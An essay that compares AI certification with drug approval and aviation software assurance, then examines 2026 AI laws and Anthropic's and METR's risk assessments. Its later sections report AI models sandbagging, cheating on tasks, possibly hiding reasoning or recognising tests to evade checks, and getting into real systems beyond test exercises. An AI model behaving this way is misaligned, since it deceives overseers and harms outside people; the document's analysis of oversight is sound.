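FDA (2017) requires labelling to include a section on the medicine's mechanism of action. If the mechanism is unknown, the section must state that this information is lacking. The eCFR, the current online edition of the federal regulations, still requires the section.

Knowledge of the mechanism affects how many trials the FDA asks for. The agency's default was long two successful trials. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026), then two of its most senior officials, announced that one trial plus supporting evidence would normally be enough. They calculate that a useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial and a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. They argue that the second trial mattered more when scientists understood less biology, and add that the FDA may still ask for more trials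 of a drug with a vague or nonspecific mechanism. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials were concerned about how Prasad and Makary had developed and announced the policy.

Bayes' rule shows why the mechanism matters here. Let *q* be the chance, before any trial, that the drug works, and suppose that a drug that works passes a trial 90 per cent of the time. Then:

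Share of passing drugs that are useless = 0.025 × (1 − *q*) / [0.025 × (1 − *q*) + 0.9 × *q*]

For two independent trials, 0.025 and 0.9 are each squared.

| Chance beforehand that the drug works | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 35% | 1.4% |

A well-understood mechanism can move a drug from the bottom row of the table towards the top. The FDA's draft likewise notes that if the disease and the drug's mechanism are poorly understood, relying on one trial at the usual significance level may produce too many false positives. More trials can therefore make up for not knowing the mechanism, at least in showing whether the drug works.

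The draft still gives mechanism less weight than trials. Strong supporting evidence generally means trials of the same drug in a related disease, or of similar drugs. Early evidence about the mechanism and dose may be enough support only if the single trial is highly persuasive. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's advisory, suggests the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial, whereas previously the drug's maker had to justify leaving it out.

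The FDA proposes to rely much more on mechanism for a few very rare diseases. Its *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) covers treatments designed for people with a particular genetic fault, who may be too few for a randomised trial. According to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026), the maker has to identify the fault, connect it clearly to the disease and aim the treatment at it. Prasad and Makary's original proposal, which Arnold & Porter summarise, also calls for evidence that the treatment hit its target and that patients then improved. A maker who understands the mechanism would therefore still have to show results in patients.

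### Lithium

Lithium, the best-known treatment for bipolar disorder, has a history much like the balloon's. In the 1940s the Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a poison in the body caused mania, the overexcited phase of the illness. He injected guinea pigs with urine from manic patients. To test whether uric acid made the urine more poisonous, he used lithium urate because it dissolves well. The animals became unusually calm, so he tried lithium without the uric acid, first on himself and then on ten manic patients. In 1949 he reported that all ten had improved. Nobody has found the poison he suspected, and the guinea pigs may have been calm because the lithium was making them ill.

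Ten patients without a comparison group prove little, because mania often passes by itself. In 1970 Poul Baastrup, Mogens Schou and colleagues in Denmark published a better test. They switched 39 of 84 patients who were doing well on lithium to a placebo without telling them. Within five months, 21 of the 39 had relapsed, and none of the 45 still on lithium had. If the treatment made no difference, the chance of all 21 relapses falling in the placebo group would be about one in 500 million. Suddenly stopping lithium may itself bring on a relapse, but later trials of other designs also found that lithium prevents relapses. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970.

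How lithium works is still unknown, according to its American label. It blocks at least two enzymes, inositol monophosphatase and GSK-3, by competing with the magnesium they need. Both enzymes take part in many processes in nerve cells. Nobody has established which of these processes steadies mood, or why lithium helps some patients greatly and others hardly at all.

Doctors do know how lithium leaves the body, and they use that knowledge to prevent fatal poisoning. The kidneys process it much like sodium, so a patient who becomes dehydrated, cuts out salt or takes certain painkillers will retain more of it. Doctors usually aim for 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles per litre of blood, and poisoning can begin at about 1.5, so they measure the level regularly. Cade had no such test, and his first patient died of lithium poisoning in 1950.

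So although doctors can't explain how lithium helps patients, they can explain its main danger well enough to predict when it will arise. The developer of the X-ray network usually can't explain why the network works or predict when it will fail.

### What the thalidomide trials left out

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative. Its maker, Chemie Grünenthal, had found no dose that would kill a mouse or a rat, and promoted the drug as unusually safe. Many women took it for morning sickness. By the time the company withdrew it in November 1961, the drug had harmed about 10,000 babies, possibly more, many of them born with severely shortened arms or legs.

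Thalidomide never reached the general American market because Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, refused to approve it. She didn't yet know about the birth defects, but she thought the evidence of safety was poor, noticed reports of nerve damage in adults, and asked what the drug might do in pregnancy.

Larger trials of the same kind would not have exposed the danger. Thalidomide causes these malformations only if the mother takes it during a couple of weeks early in pregnancy. A trial of three million men would have found no malformations, and the resulting upper limit on the risk, one in a million, would have been correct only for men.

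Knowing how thalidomide harms embryos could in principle have prevented the disaster, but the mechanism was discovered half a century too late. In 2010 researchers in Japan found that thalidomide binds to cereblon, a protein that helps determine which other proteins a cell destroys. In 2018 two groups showed that this binding makes cells destroy SALL4, a protein that an embryo needs to form its limbs. Mice have a slightly different cereblon, which partly explains why their embryos are much less sensitive to the drug. Testing thalidomide on pregnant rabbits could have given a warning much sooner, without any knowledge of the mechanism. When researchers finally did so in 1962, the rabbits had malformed young.

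In 1998, the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, twelve years before researchers discovered that the drug causes birth defects by binding to a protein called cereblon. The agency knew that thalidomide was dangerous during pregnancy but not why, so its conditions for use included pregnancy tests, contraception and a register of patients. A certifier could likewise set conditions on the use of an AI system to guard against its known faults. But the FDA knew of thalidomide's danger only because the drug had already harmed thousands of families.

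### London's argument for accuracy over explanation

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used medicine's record to argue against a general rule that medical AI must be explainable. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Structural engineers can justify a bridge from theory, because they know nearly everything that determines whether it will stand.
2. Doctors often can't justify a treatment this way. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked.
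3. Where theory is patchy, careful trials are a better guide than plausible explanations.
4. A neural network is opaque in much the same way as many treatments and many doctors' judgements, and its accuracy is easier to measure.
5. A hospital that rejects a more accurate system merely because it is opaque will therefore harm patients.

London has good evidence for the third premise. Surgeons used to remove as much of the breast as they could, on the theory that this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that it didn't. Researchers expected large doses of beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in one trial the people who took it with a form of vitamin A got more cancer and died more often. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of testing fail there, even though they usually have a plausible theory behind them.

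The fourth premise is weaker. London discusses a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and rated those with asthma as safer than average. They did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. London replies that the network was right about deaths under ordinary care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs less care. He wants regulators to approve a system only for the exact task on which it has been validated, after a trial against existing practice.

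That would prevent the mistake if somebody defined the task correctly. But the researchers noticed the asthma problem because a simpler model, trained on the same records, had learned it as a readable rule. The network's score didn't reveal it, since the test patients had received the same intensive care. A trial that let the network send people home could have revealed it too, but would have put patients with asthma at risk.

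*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of this debate, finds the case against opaque systems compelling for those that act autonomously, but not for medical AI in general. That seems about right. London's conclusion is narrower than the fourth step of the balloon argument, because he defends using an opaque system for a validated task. That could cover the X-ray network but not a chatbot that answers whatever patients ask.

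### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson had given mechanisms a larger role in 2007. Their view, now called the Russo–Williamson thesis, is that establishing that a treatment causes recovery normally takes evidence both that recovery goes with the treatment and that a mechanism connects them. A plausible mechanism makes it less likely that the correlation comes from a hidden common cause. But a treatment that works through a real mechanism may also do enough harm to cancel the benefit, and only results in patients can show whether it does.

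Both sides can cite Ignaz Semmelweis. In 1847 he made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the death rate among mothers fell from about 18 per cent in April to about 2 per cent in June. Many colleagues rejected his explanation, that doctors were carrying particles from corpses, because it didn't fit what they believed about disease. Defenders of the thesis can argue that his causal claim won general acceptance only once germ theory supplied a mechanism. Critics can answer that patients may die while doctors wait for one.

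Critics such as Jeremy Howick also point out how often reasoning from mechanisms goes wrong. People with extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and certain drugs suppress those beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. In a randomised trial published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. This result is a strong reason not to trust a mechanism alone, but it doesn't refute Russo and Williamson, who ask for both kinds of evidence.

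Lithium is a harder case for defenders of the thesis, because psychiatrists are sure that it works but can't say how. Defenders can reply that the thesis requires only good reason to think that *some* mechanism exists, and that excellent trials can provide this without showing what the mechanism is. Phyllis Illari helped clarify the difference between evidence that a mechanism exists and evidence that comes from studying one. Lithium easily meets this weaker requirement, but the thesis then adds little to the demand for good trials, except when someone wants to apply their results to new patients.

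The weak reading doesn't help someone certifying AI. Some mechanism connects an X-ray film to the network's answer even when the network relies on the printed mark. A certifier needs to know whether the mechanism responds to the disease, or at least whether the network will keep giving right answers at a different hospital.

### Trusting a computation nobody can follow

In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended trust in computer simulations that are too long for any person to check step by step. They started from reliabilism, a theory on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People trust their eyesight on these grounds without knowing how it works. For a simulation, Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that the process is reliable:

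- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- agreement between different models of the same thing;
- the past successes and failures of similar simulations;
- the judgement of experts.

This is a good answer to anyone who refuses to trust a computation until somebody has followed every step, but it applies only partly to neural networks. Physicists wrote the equations in a weather simulation and know what they mean, even if they can't follow billions of steps of arithmetic. Nobody wrote the algorithm that an X-ray network learned, so experts have less to judge.

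Agreement between models can also mislead, as it would have with D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks. "Usually right" is a low standard for a system whose rare errors could kill someone. Durán and Formanek give a certifier sound reasons to trust an opaque system where it has a track record, but that record has to match the intended use.

### How far a network resembles a drug

A lithium carbonate tablet today contains the same compound as the tablets in the Danish trial. A developer can also keep a network's weights unchanged, but many replace their models within months. A drug company that changed its molecule would have to show that the new one is safe and effective, and a certifier could apply the same rule to retrained networks.

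The FDA also approves a drug for a named condition at a stated dose. The X-ray network fits this pattern reasonably well, but a general chatbot doesn't. American doctors may, however, legally prescribe an approved drug for other conditions. A doctor who does so takes responsibility for the choice, whereas a member of the public who asks a chatbot about chest pain may not realise that nobody tested it for that.

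A larger difference is that a language model, unlike a drug, may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In one example from the FDA's draft, a trial may not count as well controlled because the drug's effects let patients guess that they are taking it, and the result depends on how far they walk in six minutes. Their guesses might affect how far they walk, but can't change the drug itself.

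Both drugs and AI systems need monitoring after approval. Doctors took about four years to connect thalidomide with malformations that anyone could see, partly because each saw only a few cases. A developer with full logs of what a model did could find such a pattern much faster. But somebody has to recognise each error first, and a missed tumour on an X-ray may not be discovered for a year.

Drug approval therefore gives limited support to approving AI without a known mechanism. It supports approving a fixed system for a narrow use, after controlled trials, with somebody watching for harm.

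### Tracing aircraft software to its requirements

Makers of airliner software normally follow a standard called DO-178C, published in 2011. How strict it is depends on what a failure could do. If a failure could cause a crash, the developer has to meet 71 objectives. Engineers write requirements for the whole system, break them down into increasingly detailed requirements for the software, and then write code to satisfy them. They must be able to trace each piece of code to a requirement, and each requirement to code and a test.

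They also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. At the strictest level, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a program permits reverse thrust only if the wheels are carrying weight and turning. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. If some code never runs in any test, either a test is missing or the code does something that isn't in the requirements.

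Nobody can test software for a billion hours, so engineers rely on knowing what each part is for. This doesn't protect against a bad requirement. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a program pushed the nose down when a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The program largely did what Boeing had specified, and 346 people died in two crashes.

Passing the coverage check can show almost nothing about a neural network. The network's code repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a single photograph might run every line. A good runway detector may have exactly the same code as a bad one because the difference is in the weights, and no engineer can write a requirement for an individual weight. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully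 through a "flow-down of requirements".

### What EASA proposes instead

EASA calls its alternative "learning assurance". In a 2021 paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the agency proposed shifting the checks to the data and the learning process and opening the black box "as much as practicable". For a runway detector, the developer would first state the operating conditions, such as daylight approaches to paved runways in good visibility. The developer would then show that its images represent those conditions, keep separate images for testing, and check the trained network for accuracy and for robustness to small changes. Monitoring would continue once the detector was in service.

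EASA released its latest text, Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. Issue 02 covered machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The new draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be elsewhere or not involved during the operation.

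A concept paper is guidance, and the rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA's conference paper, from September, lists only the first proposal.

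Learning assurance deals with faults that come from bad or missing data, which are probably common. It can't guarantee that a network has learned the right thing from good data, because the same images can produce networks that work differently, so EASA also wants evidence about the trained model. Even a network that passes all these checks will usually have weaker evidence behind it than traced code does. EASA insists that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". For now, that probably limits networks to jobs where a pilot or conventional software can catch their mistakes.

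### Proofs that don't depend on who wrote them

EASA allows one exception that is particularly useful for AI. A tool may not need approval if somebody fully and independently verifies everything it produces. For some kinds of output, a computer can do this.

For a machine-checked proof about software, a person or a program first writes the property to be proved in a formal language, for instance that the software never reads outside its own memory. The proof derives the property from the code in small logical steps, and a program called a proof checker tests each one. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and makes the model try again. The checker is small, and people have verified it separately.

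On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it had to repair bugs first. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of one operating system, so Claude's work was much faster. A proof can also cover all of the more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values of a 100-byte input, which testing cannot do.

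The proofs certify the code only for the stated properties. For one RISC-V library, they show that single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size, but they don't show that the library does everything its users want. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means, just as someone at Boeing needed to question the requirement.

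The proofs also don't certify Claude, because a dishonest model could have written the same ones and they would be just as valid. Here a user has good reason to accept an AI system's work without understanding the system or knowing how often it fails.

Researchers have proved some properties of small neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that an experimental collision-avoidance network with 300 units would never give certain wrong advice in a defined range of situations. They could state this property exactly, in terms of distances, speeds and angles. A similar proof that the X-ray network is safe would need an exact description, in terms of pixels, of what pneumonia looks like. A hospital with such a description might not need a neural network to find pneumonia, but nobody can write one yet.

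## What approval of an AI system rests on in 2026

Nobody can prove that a chatbot is safe, so whoever releases one has to rely on tests, documents and judgement. The developer decides whether to release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The laws of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois all put duties on developers, but none requires them to get official permission before release.

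Developers sometimes hold a model back. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, an internal model that seemed more powerful than the best version of Mythos at the time. OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development in August after its own tests showed rapid progress in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Each company judged its own evidence and could have decided otherwise. A developer can also still use a model it hasn't released. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily.

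Outsiders can also judge a system. A conformity assessment is a check of a product against legal requirements before it goes on sale. An independent audit is an outsider's check of a company's claims or its compliance with its own rules. A conformity assessment by an outside body is certification, because that body can refuse approval. An audit is only evidence until somebody with that power acts on it. A developer's own decision counts as certification only if the seller can be the responsible body.

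### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists scoring exams, sorting job applications and assisting in robotic surgery among the high-risk uses. The makers of such systems will have to manage risks, test for accuracy and robustness, write technical documentation, allow for human oversight and monitor the systems after sale.

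Most of this has not taken effect yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate. As a medical device, the X-ray network would probably fall under the later date. Legislators postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard may presume it complies with the matching part of the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

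For most standalone uses, Article 43 of the Act lets the maker assess its own system. An outside "notified body" mainly assesses some biometric systems and products, including many medical devices, that already needed such a body. The X-ray network would therefore get a certificate from a notified body, while a program that sorts job applications would get a declaration signed by the company selling it.

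One reason the Commission gives for the Act is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. Yet the Act does not require makers to find out. Annex IV calls for documents on the system's general logic, its main design choices and "the relevance of the different parameters". That last phrase, read literally, would require makers to explain what the weights do. Nobody could do this for a large network, so inspectors will presumably accept something much vaguer. A notified body may demand the trained model only after other reasonable checks have proved insufficient.

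Separate rules for frontier models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and test their models, including by attacking them. The Commission has not yet requested standards for these models. It points developers to a code of practice, but following the code does not bring the presumption of compliance that following standards would.

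### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing which catastrophic risks they assess and how they will respond to the findings. It also requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

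The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

| Law | Who judges the system | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | The maker, or a notified body for some products | December 2027 or August 2028 |
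| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The developer, with the Commission able to investigate and fine | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | The developer | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, with an independent auditor from 2028 | From January 2027 |

None of the state laws requires a developer to explain the learned algorithm. They make companies write down their promises, which lets others catch a company that breaks one, but a company can promise too little. An auditor might confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework without learning whether those tests would reveal a dangerous model.

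### Three ways to argue that a system is safe

A framework describes what a company will do, while a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. The writer starts with one broad claim, splits it into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each, so that a critic can see which piece of evidence the rest of the argument depends on.

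*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) classifies the possible arguments that an advanced AI system is safe. The most relevant here are inability (the system could not cause harm even if it tried), control (safeguards would prevent harm) and trustworthiness (the system could cause harm but will not).

Approval requires the least knowledge of a model's mechanism when it rests on what the model can't do. If a model keeps failing at a task even when experts help it, testers can conclude, without knowing how it reasons, that it probably can't do the task. They have to make sure that the model is trying, since it might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

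Anthropic (2025) used this argument in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and found strong reassurance against plans that need long, reliable work without detection, but less against harm from a single action. The argument's main weakness is that it stops holding as models improve, and a small improvement in reliability per step can be enough. If a plan has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, the whole plan works about 8 per cent of the time. If the next model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, the plan works about 61 per cent of the time.

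Progress is fast enough for this to matter within months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* cites a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview, introduced in April 2026, scored 54.8 per cent, and Model 2, which existed by mid-July, scored 62.8. Mythos 5 scored only 50.3, so the trend isn't smooth, and a developer could not use it to set an expiry date.

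Control requires people to understand the safeguard more than the model. A computer with no network connection keeps a model off the internet regardless of how the model works. But many safeguards are themselves neural networks, and all safeguards depend on people setting them up properly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes filters that did not run on those chats for eleven months, until April 2026.

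Anthropic's security tests had a similar lapse. The testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, and in four incidents the models got into other people's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. In August, Anthropic found the fourth, which dated from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Control can hold as long as staff keep the safeguards running and the model cannot get round them, so it also depends partly on the model's inability.

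Not knowing the mechanism weakens claims about trustworthiness most. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation" that could influence the output and that a reasonable person with full understanding would object to. The definition mentions interpretability tools that may not exist yet and allows for misalignment that nobody can observe. A developer that accepts it cannot establish trustworthiness from behaviour alone. Good behaviour is still evidence, but it is weaker if the model can tell it is being tested.

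### Anthropic's case for low risk

Anthropic's 186-page risk report from August 2026 uses all three arguments. It covers the company's models as of 15 July and concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. The company had rated the risk "very low" in February and raised the rating after the security incidents.

The report divides misalignment into kinds and estimates the risk from each as a product:

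Risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic already knows of some misalignment, such as cheating on tasks, and argues that the expected harm from it is low. It thinks it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment across a wide range of situations. It is less confident that it would have noticed misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, since testers might never create those contexts.

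Most of this depends on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the company's checks undetected. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims fail if this one is false. Its evidence is that the models did badly at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. As with other inability arguments, a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them in the tests. Models have also become better at unwritten reasoning since then, as Mythos 5.2 showed.

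The three factors also depend on one another. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model has severe hidden misalignment, that such a model would certainly attempt harm, and that monitoring normally stops 90 per cent of the harm. Multiplying gives a 0.1 per cent chance of unprevented harm. But a model whose misalignment had escaped every test would probably be harder to monitor too. If monitoring stopped only 30 per cent of its harm, the figure would be 0.7 per cent. Mowshowitz makes the same objection without numbers, and Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe in this case.

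### METR's review

METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed, as its best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

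The reviewers accepted the inability argument but doubted that the other two could provide much support. Their agreement covers the models of July 2026 but provides little evidence about their successors, because a more capable model would weaken the one argument the reviewers relied on.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Bayes' rule shows why this criticism is serious. Suppose a reader puts the odds that the risk is low at nine to one. If Anthropic's process would produce a finding of "low" 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low, but also 60 per cent of the time when it is high, the likelihood ratio is about 1.6, and the odds rise only to about 14 to one. A 186-page report would then add little evidence, as would another balloon ascent over a smoky fire.

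METR called its review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report. That version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, METR changed some wording and clarified some points but did not change its conclusions.

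Anthropic had already given part of its answer in its report, which lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Anthropic disagrees with METR mainly about how much its other evidence is worth. It had also revised its risk documents during two earlier METR reviews. In one of these, from March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because several weeks of public use had passed without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about a model already in use, but nobody can have it before a model is released.

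Anthropic gave outside evaluators more access five days before the October review came out. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR evaluators received company equipment, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company would have no veto over their published risk analysis.

The first results under closer access were mixed. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research so much that people could not control it. METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, while Anthropic's report had put them below it. An inability argument can therefore stop being valid before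 the developer notices.

Readers cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That motive is understandable, but a certificate is supposed to rest on stated evidence, and here readers have to trust METR's summary of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

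### What an honest certificate could contain

A certifier who relies on tests can still write something true and useful by claiming only what the tests support. For the X-ray network, the certificate might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | These exact weights, with this image-processing software |
| Operating conditions | Adults, three named makes of scanner, a doctor reading every film |
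| Evidence | 3,000 films of confirmed disease, chosen at random from ten hospitals, with any printed marks covered |
| Failure rate | It missed 120, or 4 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate in these conditions is below 4.7 per cent |
| Monitoring | Each month, the maker checks the network's verdicts on 500 patients whose disease doctors later confirmed |
| Expiry | Two years |
| Retesting | After any change to the weights, software or scanners, or if the network misses 32 or more of the 500 |

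The number 32 is a compromise, since a lower number would catch smaller changes but cause more false alarms. With a miss rate of 4 per cent, the network would miss about 20 of the 500 in an average month, and it would miss 32 or more by chance in fewer than one month in a hundred. If the true rate doubled to 8 per cent, the monthly check would raise the alarm about nine times in ten.

An AI system's approval can go out of date even though its weights don't wear out as balloon cloth does. Hospitals buy new scanners, diseases change, and attackers find new tricks to use against some systems. The AI Act limits notified bodies' certificates to four or five years, depending on the type of system, and requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Five years may suit a network in a machine that hospitals rarely replace, but it would be far too long for a chatbot whose users keep trying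 to get round its filters.

The certifier could not honestly add that the network recognises pneumonia, or that it will work in an eleventh hospital with a different scanner. Someone who knew what algorithm the network had learned might be able to justify both claims.

A certificate for a frontier model would need many such entries, and some would look alarming. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. That is 21 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 36 per cent. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual security filters were off, so the figure would be a poor guide to how often the filtered public model misbehaves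 in ordinary use.

### Staged release as a rope

In a staged release, a few people use the model first, and the developer widens access if nothing goes wrong. This resembles Pilâtre's tethered balloon ascents, each a little higher than the last.

Suppose 10,000 people use a model 20 times a day for two weeks, which makes 2.8 million uses. If the developer would notice every serious failure and sees none, the 3/*n* rule puts the failure rate below about 1.1 in a million. Going straight to a million users could then cause up to 21 serious failures a day, compared with up to two for 100,000 users.

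The comparison with the balloons does not hold for the first stage of testing. A tethered ascent was safer than a free flight in almost every way. Developers usually try a new model on their own staff first, which protects the public from ordinary errors but puts the model where sabotage could do the most damage. Anthropic's pilot report focused on use inside the company or a major government, because Anthropic expected models to have the most powerful access there. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also examined agents used inside the companies. For sabotage risk, internal use is closer to a free flight and needs its own approval.

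A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, much as the crew could haul down a tethered balloon, but once it has published the weights, it cannot withdraw the copies other people have downloaded.

### Cost, delay and enforcement

The Commission estimates that complying costs an extra €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). Spread over 100,000 X-rays, the higher figure is about 40 cents per X-ray. A small company whose network reads only 1,000 X-rays would pay about €40 for each, and repeating the whole process for every new version would soon cost more than many small products earn. A certifier could reduce this cost by repeating only the tests that a change might affect, but choosing those tests requires some idea of how the system works.

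The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she considers the 2026 changes mostly cosmetic, since legislators gave themselves more time and left the demands largely as they were. Delay also harms people, as London argued about medical AI, because patients go without a more accurate system while its maker completes the paperwork. This is a good argument for quick, narrow certificates, but it is much weaker for a frontier model whose worst failures could hurt people who never chose to use it.

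A more basic objection is that nobody yet knows how to audit for the worst risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on the published tests. An auditor can check a figure of 4.7 per cent by repeating the trial, but can't check a rating of "low risk" that way. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that other researchers can develop the missing standards.

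*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many personal ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Evaluators with such ties can still find real faults, as the October review shows, but they cannot stop a release.

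State law adds perhaps only a little pressure. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Companies can also loosen their own rules. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticises Anthropic for dropping its unilateral promise to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. He adds that the framework the company wrote to supplement its main safety policy contains nothing binding about internal use. Amodei defends both decisions as necessary for flexibility.

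Buyers could enforce a narrow certificate without waiting for a regulator. A hospital can refuse an X-ray network that has no certificate, or stop using one whose certificate has expired, and its insurer may require it to do so. Anthropic built Model 2 for its own staff, so nobody outside the company could refuse it.
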